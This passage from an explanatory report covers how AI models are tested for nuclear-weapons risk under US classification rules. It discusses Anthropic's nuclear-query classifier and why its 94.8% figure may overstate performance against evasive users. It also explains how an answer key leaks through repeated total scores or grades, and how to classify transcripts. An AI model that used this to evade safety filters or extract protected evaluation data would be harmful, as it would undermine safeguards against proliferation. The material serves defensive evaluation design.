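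The 94.8% figure probably overstates the classifier's performance too. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples and improved the classifier over several rounds, but did not say whether the final figures came from prompts it had held back from that process. Axios reported that the company used the synthetic prompts for training as well as testing, but Anthropic mentions them only as a check. Also, someone who wants help with a weapon and knows about the filter would not write prompts like NNSA's examples.

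These figures don't show how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons or whether the classifier can recognize RD, since a concerning conversation may contain none and one that looks like coursework may contain some. Nobody has publicly tested whether such a classifier can sort a company's evaluation transcripts into classified and unclassified piles.

### The Secret/Restricted Data cloud

In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data, built with AWS. It is the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data and will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites. The name combines a classification level (Secret) with a category (Restricted Data, or RD), so the cloud is for RD at the Secret level and not for Top Secret RD. Some press coverage incorrectly described the contents as "secret and restricted data".

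AWS already sold cloud services for classified government work, but RD needed something new because it has its own rules on access, foreign sharing and the end of protection. These rules set Secret RD apart from Secret NSI, even though the two share a level. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that this type of classified data is "unique to our mission". An administrator with a clearance for Secret NSI may not be allowed to see RD. A network that agencies share with an ally may be acceptable for Secret NSI but not for RD, if no agreement under section 144 covers the RD. A system that lifts protection on a set date is unsuitable for RD. Whoever authorizes a system for RD has to check all of these points again, even if the building is secure.

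If no cloud had enterprise authorization for RD before June 2026, the top secret environment used to test Claude in 2024 either had a narrower authorization, perhaps for one site or project, or had none. If it had none, the testers should have kept RD out of it, and they could not have asked the most revealing questions. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said publicly which was the case.

The new cloud would be a natural place for a nuclear evaluation, but none is publicly known to run there, though NNSA could run one without announcing it. NNSA listed the cloud's uses as product development, engineering, simulation and data analytics, along with work for the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In January 2026, FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* reported a related contract, also about using AI, under which the agency would pay AWS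 $10 million to "validate core AI concepts" in a classified cloud. Testing whether a model is useful to cleared weapons scientists is different from testing whether it is dangerous in other hands, though the two tests may share some questions.

### Federal instructions on classified nuclear testing

No public presidential directive now requires an agency to test AI models for nuclear danger. President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, issued in October 2024 and also known as National Security Memorandum 25, did so until June 2026. It gave the Department of Energy 120 days to seek a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of whether models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to act mainly through NNSA, together with the National Security Agency and the AI Safety Institute.

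The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. The new memorandum's public text covers AI testing at length but does not address whether a commercial model could help someone build a weapon. It calls for standard test methods and, if Congress provides the money, a plan for an "AI test range", both for the government's own national security uses of AI. It also calls for joint red-team exercises with willing companies to help them secure their technology.

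The memorandum also required a classified annex within 90 days, by early September. The annex may contain an instruction on nuclear testing, but the public would not know.

An executive order from the same month, EO 14409, did set up classified testing of commercial models, but for cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies will design secret benchmarks and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers would then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to selected partners. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes submitting models as voluntary. The order shows that the administration is willing to test commercial models in secret, and a nuclear version would not need a new kind of institution.

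Nuclear testing of AI models is still lawful without the 2024 instruction. NNSA began testing Claude six months before that instruction existed, and the new memorandum preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A company can still ask NNSA for a test, but it can no longer cite a published order requiring NNSA to be able to run one.

Political disputes can also interrupt the work. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop limits on its military use. Salem quoted an agency spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of that technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The company regained its federal contractor status on 12 June, according to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*,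 and Klare wrote in September that many agencies were still using Claude while the dispute continued in court. None of these sources reports what happened to the nuclear testing.

### What other developers and CAISI disclose

The government's main contact for testing commercial models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The new agreements "support testing in classified environments", and experts from across government may take part.

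NIST does not mention nuclear weapons in the announcement, so the agreements may allow nuclear tests even if none has taken place. The figure of 40 does not show how many concerned nuclear subjects. A classified environment might also not be authorized for RD.

OpenAI has disclosed a different kind of nuclear work. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported in January 2025 that the company would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three weapons laboratories. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on AI safety. The model would support the laboratories' own work, and the article describes no test of whether it could help an outsider. But the arrangement shows that a developer can have cleared staff, who could in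 principle read classified evaluation results that their colleagues cannot.

Companies' general safety reports are not much help either. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists evaluations of chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, but no nuclear ones. Anthropic's nuclear testing is the best known of any developer's, so this may only mean that it reports such work elsewhere or not at all. If a safety report omits nuclear tests, that is not evidence that nobody ran one or that one went well.

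#### Example – Choosing an arrangement without a government partner

The tester's company has no agreement with NNSA and plans to release a new model in three months. It runs proxy questions on its own systems, keeps the answers short, gives few people access, and does not ask about weapon design. The model scores better than any earlier one.

The company cannot tell from this whether the model is dangerous. Writing harder questions that come closer to weapons would not help, because nobody on the staff could grade the answers and each step closer would make a spill more likely. The company contacts CAISI and asks to arrange a nuclear evaluation with NNSA.

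Before handing over the model, the company should ask whether the system that will run it is authorized for RD and at which level, and whether the government will test the version customers will get or one without safeguards. It should also agree in writing on what results it will receive. A "pass" or "fail" would help it decide whether to release the model, and a list of indicators would help its engineers build a filter, but NNSA may be able to provide only one of these. If the government cannot finish within three months, the company has to decide whether to delay the release or go ahead knowing only how well the model does on textbook physics.

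## Protecting test questions, answer keys and scores

Whichever arrangement a company chooses, the test questions and scores can reveal RD, even if the model never writes any. A team will probably guard the answer key but might email the questions to a contractor for a formatting check, because they seem safe without the answers.

### What a question reveals

A test question can reveal part of a secret even to a reader who cannot answer it. For example, a chemist who knows the secret recipe for a soft drink might write the exam question "How hot should the syrup be when the vanilla goes in: 40, 50, 60 or 70 degrees?" The reader learns that the drink contains vanilla, that the vanilla goes into warm syrup, and that the temperature matters enough to test. The right temperature is almost certainly between 40 and 70 degrees, and the answer key would only narrow that range.

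A weapons question written by someone with access to Restricted Data can also reveal secrets, because its wording may imply secret facts. Its wrong answers may be revealing too, because a good examiner chooses mistakes that competent people make. A list of such mistakes could save a weapons builder from trying them.

The number of questions on each subject shows what the author thinks is important. If a test covers six steps of a process, with 150 questions on step 4 and 30 on each of the others, a reader can infer that the author considers step 4 the hard part. Difficulty ratings, point weights, or a scoring rubric that gives half its marks to one consideration can reveal the same thing.

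If uncleared staff had written the same questions from textbooks, the emphasis on step 4 would show only what outsiders believe. But a cleared expert can add his own judgement just by removing questions. If he removes 60 of 360 draft questions as pointless, the remaining 300 reflect what he knows.

The Department of Energy applies similar reasoning to reading lists. Its *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), a bulletin for staff with access to classified information, lets them collect public articles on subjects such as nuclear weapons. It forbids them to limit a collection to articles that contain classified information. Although each article is public, only someone with access to classified information could have made that selection.

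### Classification by compilation

A set of questions can be classified even if each question is unclassified on its own. Under section 1045.130(c)(2) of *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a large number of often similar pieces of unclassified information may merit classification as a "compilation" if their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. Compilation can also raise the classification level of information that is already classified.

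If a classification guide has a topic that applies to the compilation, an RD Derivative Classifier may classify the set. If none does, the Director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides whether the set is RD. Most cases probably go to the Director because, according to the department's May 2005 classification newsletter, compilations do not usually have a basis in guidance. An outsider cannot tell whether any guide now has a topic on AI test sets.

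The regulation forbids "portion marking" (labelling each paragraph with its own classification) in a document classified by compilation. It gives no reason, but an obvious one is that every question in the set would carry a "U" for unclassified, and a reader could take the labels as permission to copy out the whole set, one question at a time. The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), the order that governs classification within the department, also requires a statement that the document "must not be used as a source document". Otherwise a classifier who found one of the questions in a new document might classify that document merely because the question had been part of the set.

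An evaluation team therefore cannot protect such a set by flagging its sensitive rows in a database. It has to control the whole file.

Specialists have long disagreed about whether unclassified items can add up to a secret. Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that in general they cannot. He quoted a 1958 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin: "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." He relied on what classifiers call the keystone principle, that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If each part is unclassified, he reasoned, putting the parts together cannot reveal a secret, and an adversary could collect them anyway.

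Quist did not apply this rule to compilations in which the compiler had added "substantive value", for example by using expert judgement to select the items. He compared such compilations to trade secrets, which can consist of a unique combination of well-known industrial processes. He also quoted Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that the completeness of a compilation for its purpose may be classified, as may the fact that it represents an official evaluation.

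A test set selected by a weapons expert could therefore be classified under either Quist's analysis or the current regulation. They differ over a set that uncleared staff have compiled from textbooks. Quist would leave it unclassified however useful it was, while the regulation might allow it to be classified because it mentions arrangement and completeness. Quist's argument is stronger here, because classifying the set would do little to stop anyone with the same textbooks from compiling it again.

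### Three hundred unclassified questions

Suppose that scientists at a national laboratory write the six-step test described above for an AI company, under an agreement between the two. The company wants to run all 300 questions on its own unclassified system. A derivative classifier at the laboratory finds each question unclassified but suspects that the set as a whole is classified. No guide topic applies, so the matter goes to the Director, whose decision could take up to 90 days. Until then, the laboratory must protect the set as at least Secret RD. The laboratory has three ways to give the company something sooner.

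**Splitting the set.** The laboratory could divide the questions into ten files of 30. If it divides them at random, each file will have about 15 questions on step 4 and about three on each of the other steps, so a single file still reveals the author's emphasis on step 4. Dividing them by subject would hide that emphasis from someone with one file, but whoever held the step 4 file would have every question on that step. Either way, anyone who obtains all the files has the original set, and at a company with shared storage, most of the engineers could have access to them all.

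Splitting also conflicts with the keystone principle, which *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) states as a rule for that laboratory's classifiers. Read strictly, the principle is hard to reconcile with compilation, because every item in a compilation may be unclassified. Quist's idea of added value offers a way to reconcile them, because it places the secret in the expert's selection, which no single question contains. Splitting the files does not remove that selection, because the files together still contain it.

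**Removing questions.** The laboratory could cut the questions on step 4 from 150 to 30, leaving 180 questions spread evenly over the six steps. The set would no longer emphasize step 4, but a reviewer would still have to check what the remaining questions reveal. With a fifth of the questions, the margin of error for step 4, the step that the experts care about most, would also more than double.

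Thinning fails if the 120 discarded questions later appear in another dataset. Quist quoted a 1959 bulletin about a similar problem with production and shipping records, which revealed little individually but could be added up to a significant total. The bulletin's solution was to classify enough of the records that nobody could assemble a revealing number of them at the lower level. The laboratory would likewise have to control the discarded questions.

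It should thin the set before anyone classifies it. Once a document is marked as containing RD, only people the department has authorized may declassify it. The department's order also requires two knowledgeable people to review a redacted version of a classified document. The second must be a Derivative Declassifier, an official with specific authority to declassify.

**Using a classified addendum.** The regulation recommends moving RD into a separate classified addendum when it is important to release as much as possible or to make a document easier to handle. This is harder here because no single question contains RD, so the laboratory must work out which material reveals the experts' judgement. It would probably move the answer key, the difficulty ratings, any notes on why the wrong options are tempting, and the 120 extra questions on step 4. The company would receive the other 180 questions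 without answers.

An addendum is the best choice for this test because the laboratory keeps the full version and can still run it on a classified system. The company gets a version it can use, but it cannot read the addendum without the necessary clearances. The laboratory should renumber the public questions, since a jump from question 90 to question 211 would show where questions were removed and how many.

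### Why grading can disclose a secret

An expert can also disclose RD by grading an answer. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, the "no comment" rule (section 1045.65) bars people with access to RD from confirming the accuracy or classification of suspected RD in the open literature. The department's bulletin defines a comment as any activity that would let an unauthorized person locate classified information or confirm that it is classified or accurate.

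This covers more than spoken remarks. The department's training slides for the bulletin, also titled *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), give the example of a public web page with classified information in its third paragraph. An employee may send a colleague the link, but adding "Check out paragraph 3" counts as a comment.

Dismissive remarks also count as comments. The slides warn employees against calling a published design "a joke" or saying that an article understated a weapon's yield. By the same reasoning, marking an answer "incorrect" can be a comment, just as marking it "correct" can. If a question has four options, marking three of them "incorrect" reveals the right one.

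Refusing to grade an answer can also reveal information. In another example from the slides, an official says there are no nuclear weapons in country x or country y, then answers "no comment" about country z. An expert who grades 299 answers and leaves one blank makes the same mistake. The bulletin recommends a reply that covers a whole subject, such as "We do not comment on this type of information." A laboratory could follow this advice by deciding which topics it will grade for a company before seeing any of the model's answers, and declining everything else.

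The bulletin cites an older section number for the rule, but the Department of Energy's *Statutes, Regulations, and Directives for Classification Program* page still lists the bulletin. The department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order approved in August, replaced one of the security orders the bulletin cites but does not list the bulletin among the directives it cancels.

#### Is a model's output open literature?

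The rule is written for open literature, and it is unclear whether a model's output qualifies. The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction* to part 1045 do not include the term. The bulletin uses it for publications, presentations and other publicly available resources. The training slides, issued a month later, describe it more loosely as information outside the federal government.

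A transcript posted online is open literature under both descriptions, but a private test log fits only the looser one. An answer from a public chatbot is harder to categorize, because anyone can ask the same question but may not get the same answer. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can run the model and reproduce its outputs, which strengthens the argument that those outputs are publicly available.

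Los Alamos seems to apply the policy to unpublished material too. Sinkula tells derivative classifiers to follow it when someone asks them to review an email or other document from outside the laboratory that contains unmarked classified information, and to send that person to the Classification Office. An unpublished transcript that an AI company emails to an acquaintance at Los Alamos would fit that description.

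The Atomic Energy Act's criminal provisions on disclosing RD do not depend on whether the text was open literature, so an expert gains little by arguing that a private transcript falls outside the rule.

#### When the model was guessing

Suppose an uncleared tester asks a model for a certain number 20 times and gets 20 different values, one of which happens to match a classified figure. The list is almost worthless to the tester, who cannot tell which value is right. If a cleared expert then marks the fourteenth value "correct", the tester learns the figure. It doesn't matter that the model was only guessing, because the expert supplied nearly all of the useful information.

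Not every grade is secret. Marking a textbook answer "correct" discloses nothing, because the fact is not RD. But an uncleared company cannot tell which grades are harmless, and asking the expert to identify the dangerous ones would itself prompt a comment.

An automated grade of "correct" still reveals a cleared expert's judgement if the grader model compares answers with a key the expert wrote. But grades from a physicist who has never had access to RD show only what an outsider believes.

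### How total scores reveal individual answers

A company might ask the laboratory to withhold the individual grades and report only the total. This helps less than it seems to if the company has the questions and the model's answers.

Suppose a model scores 212 out of 300. The company runs the test again, and only the answer to question 87 changes, from A to C. The score rises to 213, so the company now knows that C is correct. A score of 211 would have meant that A was correct, and a score of 212 would have meant that the answer was B or D.

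Someone who could submit any answers he liked could recover the entire key in this way. He would answer A to every question, then change one answer at a time. Each question would take at most two more attempts, so 601 total scores would be enough for all 300 questions, and a more efficient method would need fewer.

The same thing could happen unintentionally. Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test them automatically. Many answers change between checkpoints, so comparing two scores may not reveal any correct answers. But each score gives an equation about the key, and a test of 300 four-option questions has 900 unknowns. If the answers varied enough, an engineer could use about 900 scores to solve for the key with ordinary algebra. A team that tested a checkpoint every hour would have 900 scores in less than six weeks.

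Some single scores also reveal which answers are correct. If a model gets 12 out of 12 on one topic, all of its answers on that topic are correct. Scores for small groups of questions are therefore riskier than a total for the whole test. Corrections can also reveal how an answer was graded. If the laboratory withdraws a faulty question and changes the score from 213 out of 300 to 212 out of 299, readers can tell that it had marked the model's answer to that question correct.

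### Ways to report scores

The laboratory can reduce this leakage by reporting less detail, reporting less often, or giving only a conclusion.

| Remedy | What it still reveals | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse bands, such as quarters of the scale | An individual grade, if one answer moves the score across a boundary | Small improvements and declines |
| Fixed occasions, such as one report for each released model | Any grades that follow from a single report, such as a perfect score | Feedback during development |
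| A conclusion only | Whether the model passed, and perhaps roughly how well it did | Any explanation of the result, and any means of checking it |

Rounding is the weakest form of banding. On a 300-question test, rounding to the nearest whole percent still reveals one in three one-point changes. With four equal bands, only three of the 300 possible one-point steps cross a boundary. Four bands therefore protect well against accidents, but much less against someone who can choose the answers, because they can bring the score up to a boundary and then test questions one at a time.

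Reporting scores only on fixed occasions prevents that, provided the laboratory refuses requests for reruns. Suppose it reports only on released models, and the next model answers 90 questions differently and scores 20 points higher. The company learns that at least 20 of the 90 new answers are correct, but not which ones. However, engineers cannot then use the test to check whether a recent change has helped.

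Conclusions about the model as a whole reveal the least. A conclusion such as "The model explained step 4 correctly" reveals more because it confirms that a particular answer is accurate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's point about official evaluations also applies here, since a government laboratory's verdict on a text can be sensitive even if the text came from public sources.

For most companies, the best arrangement would be for the laboratory to report scores in coarse bands, on fixed occasions, to a few named people. The laboratory could also run the test itself and keep the model's answers, since someone who has never seen those answers can learn little about the key from a score. Both sides should agree on the format before testing begins, because if the laboratory reported bands for five steps and then withheld the sixth, the company would notice the omission, just as the audience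 would in the example of country z.

### Review before publication

An RD Derivative Classifier can review material that will stay private. Under 10 CFR 1045.125(b), material intended for public release, including results, must go to the Director of the Office of Classification or a department official with delegated authority if it may contain RD. A company working under a laboratory agreement should assume that this requirement covers it. Whether it covers a wholly private company depends on the disputed reach of part 1045, but asking for a review is the cautious course.

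A paper that draws only on public sources may still need review, since those sources can contain Restricted Data. Within the Department of Energy, the department's order also covers public web pages and testimony to Congress.

According to Sinkula, Los Alamos authors can publish without review by the laboratory's Classification Office if their work falls within a "designated unclassified subject area" and goes through the laboratory's release system. A company that expects to publish often could propose a similar arrangement to the department, covering subjects such as textbook reactor physics.

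The company should submit everything readers will receive, including appendices, charts, sample questions and any code repository that contains the test. It should also list what it has already published from the same set, because five papers with 60 harmless sample questions each may together reveal all 300. Section 1045.125 sets no deadline for the reviewer, so the company should allow plenty of time. In its training slides, the department tells staff not to send potentially classified information by ordinary email or discuss it on an ordinary telephone line. A company without a secure channel should first describe the paper in general terms and ask how to deliver it.

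If the reviewer asks for a cut, the company should not publicize what it removed. A footnote saying the government withheld the score for step 4 would direct readers to the sensitive subject.

### How companies word their results

Public statements about nuclear-risk tests of AI models reveal very little about what the models can do. Anthropic's August 2025 account of its work with NNSA gives the purpose of the testing, "to assess our models for nuclear proliferation risks", but no result for any model.

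The figures in that account describe only Anthropic's filter for nuclear conversations, though a reader could mistake the "94.8% detection rate for nuclear weapons queries" for a finding about Claude. Anthropic published the totals without the test prompts or individual results, so outsiders have no answers to match against the score.

A company that wants to report on the model itself could publish the model's score on textbook questions, once any necessary review is complete, and state that the questions do not measure the ability to build a weapon. It could add: "Government experts also evaluated this model. We do not publish details of those evaluations for any model." The words "for any model" matter because if a company announced reassuring results for two models and then said nothing about the next, readers could infer that the next model's results were worrying.

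## Reviewing and classifying transcripts

After a laboratory has agreed how to report its scores, it still has to handle the transcripts behind them, any of which may contain RD. Only an RD Derivative Classifier can decide whether a transcript does. The Department of Energy designed its review procedure for documents that people write one at a time, so it suits a single transcript, but an evaluation can produce thousands in an afternoon.

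### One transcript from start to finish

Suppose a national laboratory tests a company's model on a system authorized for Secret RD. One six-page transcript contains a prompt, the model's recorded reasoning, two tool calls and a final answer. Fact A appears in the reasoning on page 4 but not in the final answer.

Before anyone reviews a transcript, 10 CFR 1045.125 requires the laboratory to protect it at the highest classification level and category it might contain. The engineer who runs the test usually has to judge this without a classification guide. Secret Restricted Data is a sensible default for text about weapon design, because the regulation sets the same minimum for matter that no guide covers. If the engineer suspects that the text is Top Secret, she should keep it off Secret systems and call the laboratory's security staff.

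She then marks the transcript as a working paper, which she can do without classifier authority. She dates it, puts "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the front cover, and puts the highest potential level and category at the top and bottom of each page. For formats such as flash drives and recordings, the regulation accepts standard markings "to the extent practicable", provided that anyone who holds or opens the item can tell that it contains RD. A log file has no cover or pages, so the engineer could put the marking in the file name, on the first line, and on the label of any drive that holds a copy.

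Next she sends the transcript to an RD Derivative Classifier, who may decide only on subjects within his expertise. A six-page transcript can cover both weapon physics and the production of nuclear material, so it may need two classifiers. According to Sinkula, classifiers at Los Alamos hold a Q clearance, pass a test every two years, and are almost always senior scientists or engineers. The laboratory tells them to decline a document if they doubt their knowledge of it, even when it falls within their assigned subjects. A classifier from another agency can help if the laboratory's agency accepts his authority.

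The classifier compares the transcript with a classification guide, a bulletin that interprets or extends a guide, or a source document with its own paragraph-by-paragraph markings. According to Sinkula, the classifier looks for information that "in substance, is the same" as something the guidance describes as classified, even if the wording differs. Fact A counts whether it appears on page 4 or in the final answer. The classifier also considers how someone could use the information and what a reader could infer from its context. If two guide topics fit equally well but give different levels, the classifier applies the stricter one until someone resolves the conflict.

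Reviewers may not be able to classify a transcript by comparing it with the laboratory's own classified answer key. A key classified by compilation has no paragraph markings, so it cannot serve as a source document. Even if the key has markings, Los Alamos lets its classifiers use a source document instead of a guide for RD only in limited circumstances.

Suppose a transcript contains fact A, which the guide lists as Confidential RD, and a tool call in it returned Secret NSI. The classifier marks the whole transcript Secret RD, combining the highest level with the highest category, although no single statement in it is Secret RD.

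The final markings are as follows.

| Where | What it must show |
|---|---|
| Front page, top and bottom | The overall level (the category is optional here) |
| Front page, admonishment | That the document contains RD as the Act defines it, and that unauthorized disclosure can bring administrative and criminal sanctions |
| Title | The title's own level and category, immediately before its text |
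| Front page, authority block | Who classified the document and on what basis |
| Interior pages, top and bottom | The level and category of the whole document or of that page |
| Back cover or back page | The overall level |

The authority block identifies the classifier by name and position or by a unique identifier, along with the agency and office if these are not otherwise evident. Its "Derived From" line gives the guide's short title, its date, the agency that issued it and, when available, the office. The regulation illustrates the two lines with an invented classifier and guide:

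- Classified By: Jane Doe, Nuclear Analyst, DOE, CTI-61
- Derived From: CG-ABC-1, 10/16/2014, DOE OC

If the classifier used several guides or sources, the second line may read "Multiple Sources", and a list of them must accompany every copy. The block has no declassification date, because RD is never declassified automatically.

Marking each paragraph of a transcript separately is optional for Restricted Data (RD). It takes longer, but it would show later readers, for example, that the RD is on page 4 and that most of the transcript is ordinary physics.

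The laboratory then stores the transcript on a system authorized for its level and category. If the classifier finds nothing classified, someone must still check the transcript for Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information before it moves to an ordinary network.

Classifiers will sometimes make mistakes, including classifying a document too highly. At Los Alamos, for example, marking a Confidential RD document as Secret RD counts as misclassification. The Department of Energy's 2014 order on identifying classified information protects classifiers from penalties if they acted within their authority and interpreted the guidance reasonably. The same order requires the laboratory to identify the relevant guidance, or approve the use of source documents, for any work that may produce classified documents. A laboratory that does this before the test will know early if no guide covers the subject.

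### When a working paper needs final markings

A transcript can remain a working paper for a while. A classifier must review it, and the laboratory must mark it as a final document, when the laboratory:

- releases it outside the "originating activity";
- keeps it for more than 180 days after its date of origin or last change;
- files it permanently.

The eCFR text defines an originating activity as the development of specific matter within an organization, within a working group or between persons, including coordination for classification review. Sending the transcript to the classifier is therefore not a release. Showing it to the company's two cleared engineers probably isn't one either, if they belong to the group that runs the test. Sending it to NNSA headquarters as evidence for a report is probably a release.

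The regulation sets no separate deadline for reviewing matter that will stay private, so the 180 days serve as the deadline for most transcripts. Counting from the last change creates a loophole, because a log that software keeps adding to never reaches 180 days. A laboratory should close each transcript when its run ends and count from that day.

#### Output from a classified system

Section 1045.145 covers output from a classified computer system that is marked as RD. The output needs no further review if it is a properly marked working paper or a properly marked final product that an authorized person has reviewed. Software can apply working-paper markings, so an engineer can print a transcript inside the laboratory without waiting for a classifier.

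All other output "must be reviewed in accordance with § 1045.30". But section 1045.30 contains the regulation's definitions and has no review procedure. The drafters probably meant section 1045.125, which specifies who reviews what. A laboratory that follows section 1045.125 should record that it read the reference this way.

If the system automatically marks every output as a Secret RD working paper, readers can't use the marking to tell one transcript from another, and a page of textbook physics gets the same handling as page 4.

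### When no guide applies

If a model produces something that no classification guide covers, the classifier cannot decide alone whether it is classified. Sinkula warns that information is not unclassified just because a guide omits it, and under some guide topics classifiers must refer certain new developments to a higher authority.

Under section 1045.135, the classifier first asks his agency's RD Management Official, or an associate, who may know of other guidance. If neither can find any, the official must send the matter to the Director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification. Within 30 days the Director must determine whether current guidance already classifies the information and, if so, supply that guidance. If it does not, the Director makes an initial determination and must report the result within 90 days of receiving the matter. In the meantime everyone must protect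 the transcript as at least Secret RD. (For information from a wholly private test, the decision belongs to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary.)

A referral that takes the full 90 days will meet the 180-day deadline only if the Director receives the transcript within 90 days of its creation. A laboratory that leaves its hardest transcripts until last will probably miss it.

The Director begins with the regulation's presumptions about which subjects are RD and which are unclassified, and then weighs seven criteria in section 1045.70:

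1. whether the information is so widely known, or so readily apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would damage the credibility of classification;
2. whether publication would help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise jeopardize an American weapon;
3. whether it would significantly help potential adversaries with weapons, weapons materials or other military uses of nuclear energy;
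4. whether it would help terrorists build a weapon, produce nuclear material or use such material in an attack;
5. whether publication would harm foreign relations;
6. whether publication would benefit the public, including through discussion, education and economic growth;
7. whether publication would make a government program cheaper or more acceptable to the public.

The regulation does not rank these criteria, and a model's output can bring them into conflict. Suppose that three publicly available models all state fact A when an ordinary user asks. This is some evidence that fact A is readily apparent, and classifying it might look foolish, so the first criterion favours leaving it unclassified. But terrorists can also get fact A from these models, so the fourth criterion may favour classifying it. The decision would also depend on how reliably the models state fact A and whether a reader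 could tell it from their wrong answers.

The Director may not classify information to conceal a violation of law or an administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. A test therefore cannot be classified just because it makes the company or the laboratory look careless.

The Director cannot classify information if significant doubt remains, but an engineer or classifier who is in doubt must still protect the transcript until the Director decides. The limit on the Director reverses an old habit. A 1990s review by the department's Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group listed "When in doubt, classify" first among the working practices that had developed over 50 years.

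The Director must add new determinations to the guides, as appropriate. The first transcript that involves a new question may take 90 days, but classifiers can then use the updated guides to handle later transcripts that involve the same question themselves.

### How two unclassified facts can make a classified statement

Two unclassified facts may together produce a classified statement by association. Similarly, everyone may know that a company plans a new factory and that a town has just sold a large field, but it may be a secret that the factory will be built in that field.

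For facts to be classified by association, they must combine "in a specific way". If a transcript says that fact A is the reason for fact B, it states the classified association explicitly. If the prompt mentions A and a search result mentions B four pages later, the classifier has to judge whether a reader would connect them. This requires the whole transcript, because an excerpt containing only B would look harmless.

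If the laboratory marks paragraphs separately, it must mark both the paragraph with A and the paragraph with B at the level and category of the association, even though each fact is unclassified alone. Otherwise, someone could copy the two "unclassified" paragraphs and put them side by side.

An association can also appear after the review. Sinkula notes that someone replying to an email may create one by adding a comment to the original message. UCOR's *All Materials Within a Classified Subject Area Must Be Reviewed*, a notice from a Department of Energy contractor, tells staff that adding information to a reviewed document creates a new document that needs its own review. Evaluation teams routinely annotate transcripts with grades, tags and notes for colleagues. The laboratory should therefore let the graders finish before it sends a transcript for review. If anyone annotates the transcript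 later, it has to go back to the classifier.

### Why text from public sources still needs review

A model with web search may copy a paragraph from a public page into its answer. The page's address in the tool call does not show that the paragraph is unclassified, because the open literature may contain information that is still RD. Under section 1045.125(e), anyone who puts potentially classified information from the open literature into new matter must have that matter reviewed in the usual way.

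The source still matters to the classifier. A classifier at Los Alamos may treat information as unclassified if it is identical to information that the Department of Energy, the Defense Department or another agency has officially released as unclassified. A tool call that leads to an official publication can therefore settle the question in minutes, while one that leads to an enthusiast's website does not. Sinkula cautions that information in congressional records or hearings has not necessarily been officially released, and that old classification markings on public documents often don't reflect their current status.

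If an unauthorized disclosure in a public source is authoritative or credible enough, the department's Director for Environment, Health, Safety and Security will examine whether to declassify the information. That decision applies wherever the information appears, and a classifier reviewing one transcript cannot make it.

It is harder to tell whether text that a model writes from memory comes from the open literature, because there is no source address to check. The regulation refers to matter that "incorporates" information from the open literature, and a paraphrase of something in the training data arguably does so. The question has little practical effect, however, because the general review rule covers any text that potentially contains RD, whatever its source.

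### Whether a wrong answer can be Restricted Data

Models often generate false text that sounds authoritative, and some of it will look like a weapon design. Part 1045 has no express rule on whether a false but plausible design can be RD.

Neither the Act's definition nor the test for new information mentions accuracy. But the regulation defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", and "facts" and "knowledge" usually imply truth. A design that could never work would also usually pose too little risk to be classified, unless it helped the reader arrive at one that would work.

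A false but plausible design can still be RD, most obviously because of the parts that are true. Most wrong answers are only partly wrong. If a model describes ten features of a design and gets one wrong, the other nine may still match topics in a classification guide. The effect of an error also depends on how broad the topic is. If the topic covers a particular number, a wrong number is not the same information in substance, but if it covers a general approach, a flawed account may still reveal that approach.

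The classifier's decisions can also reveal secrets when they go back to people without clearances. In the earlier example, a model gave 20 different values for one number. If the classifier clears 19 of those transcripts as unclassified and keeps the twentieth, the company learns which value is the secret one, even though no one graded the answers. It is safer to keep all 20 as working papers and ask the Director how to treat them as a group.

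The closest published guidance concerns foreign weapons programs. Sinkula's handbook treats an American government evaluation of information about such a program as RD if the evaluation "confirms or impugns" the information's credibility. By analogy, a weapons scientist's note that a model's design would fail could be more sensitive than the design itself. The "no comment" rule covers such denials too. An engineer without access to RD should therefore never remove a transcript from review because it looks wrong. A reviewer with access should not write the reason for doubting it in an unclassified log.

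### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose the laboratory runs each of 500 questions 20 times, producing 10,000 transcripts that average 1,500 words. A human classifier reading 250 words a minute would need six minutes for each transcript and 1,000 hours for all of them.

One person reading for 40 hours a week would finish in 25 weeks, or 175 days, which is five days under the 180-day limit. That assumes the reader takes no holidays and never consults a guide. If consulting the guides and recording a decision added nine minutes per transcript, the job would take 2,500 hours. Few senior weapons scientists would agree to spend more than a year on it.

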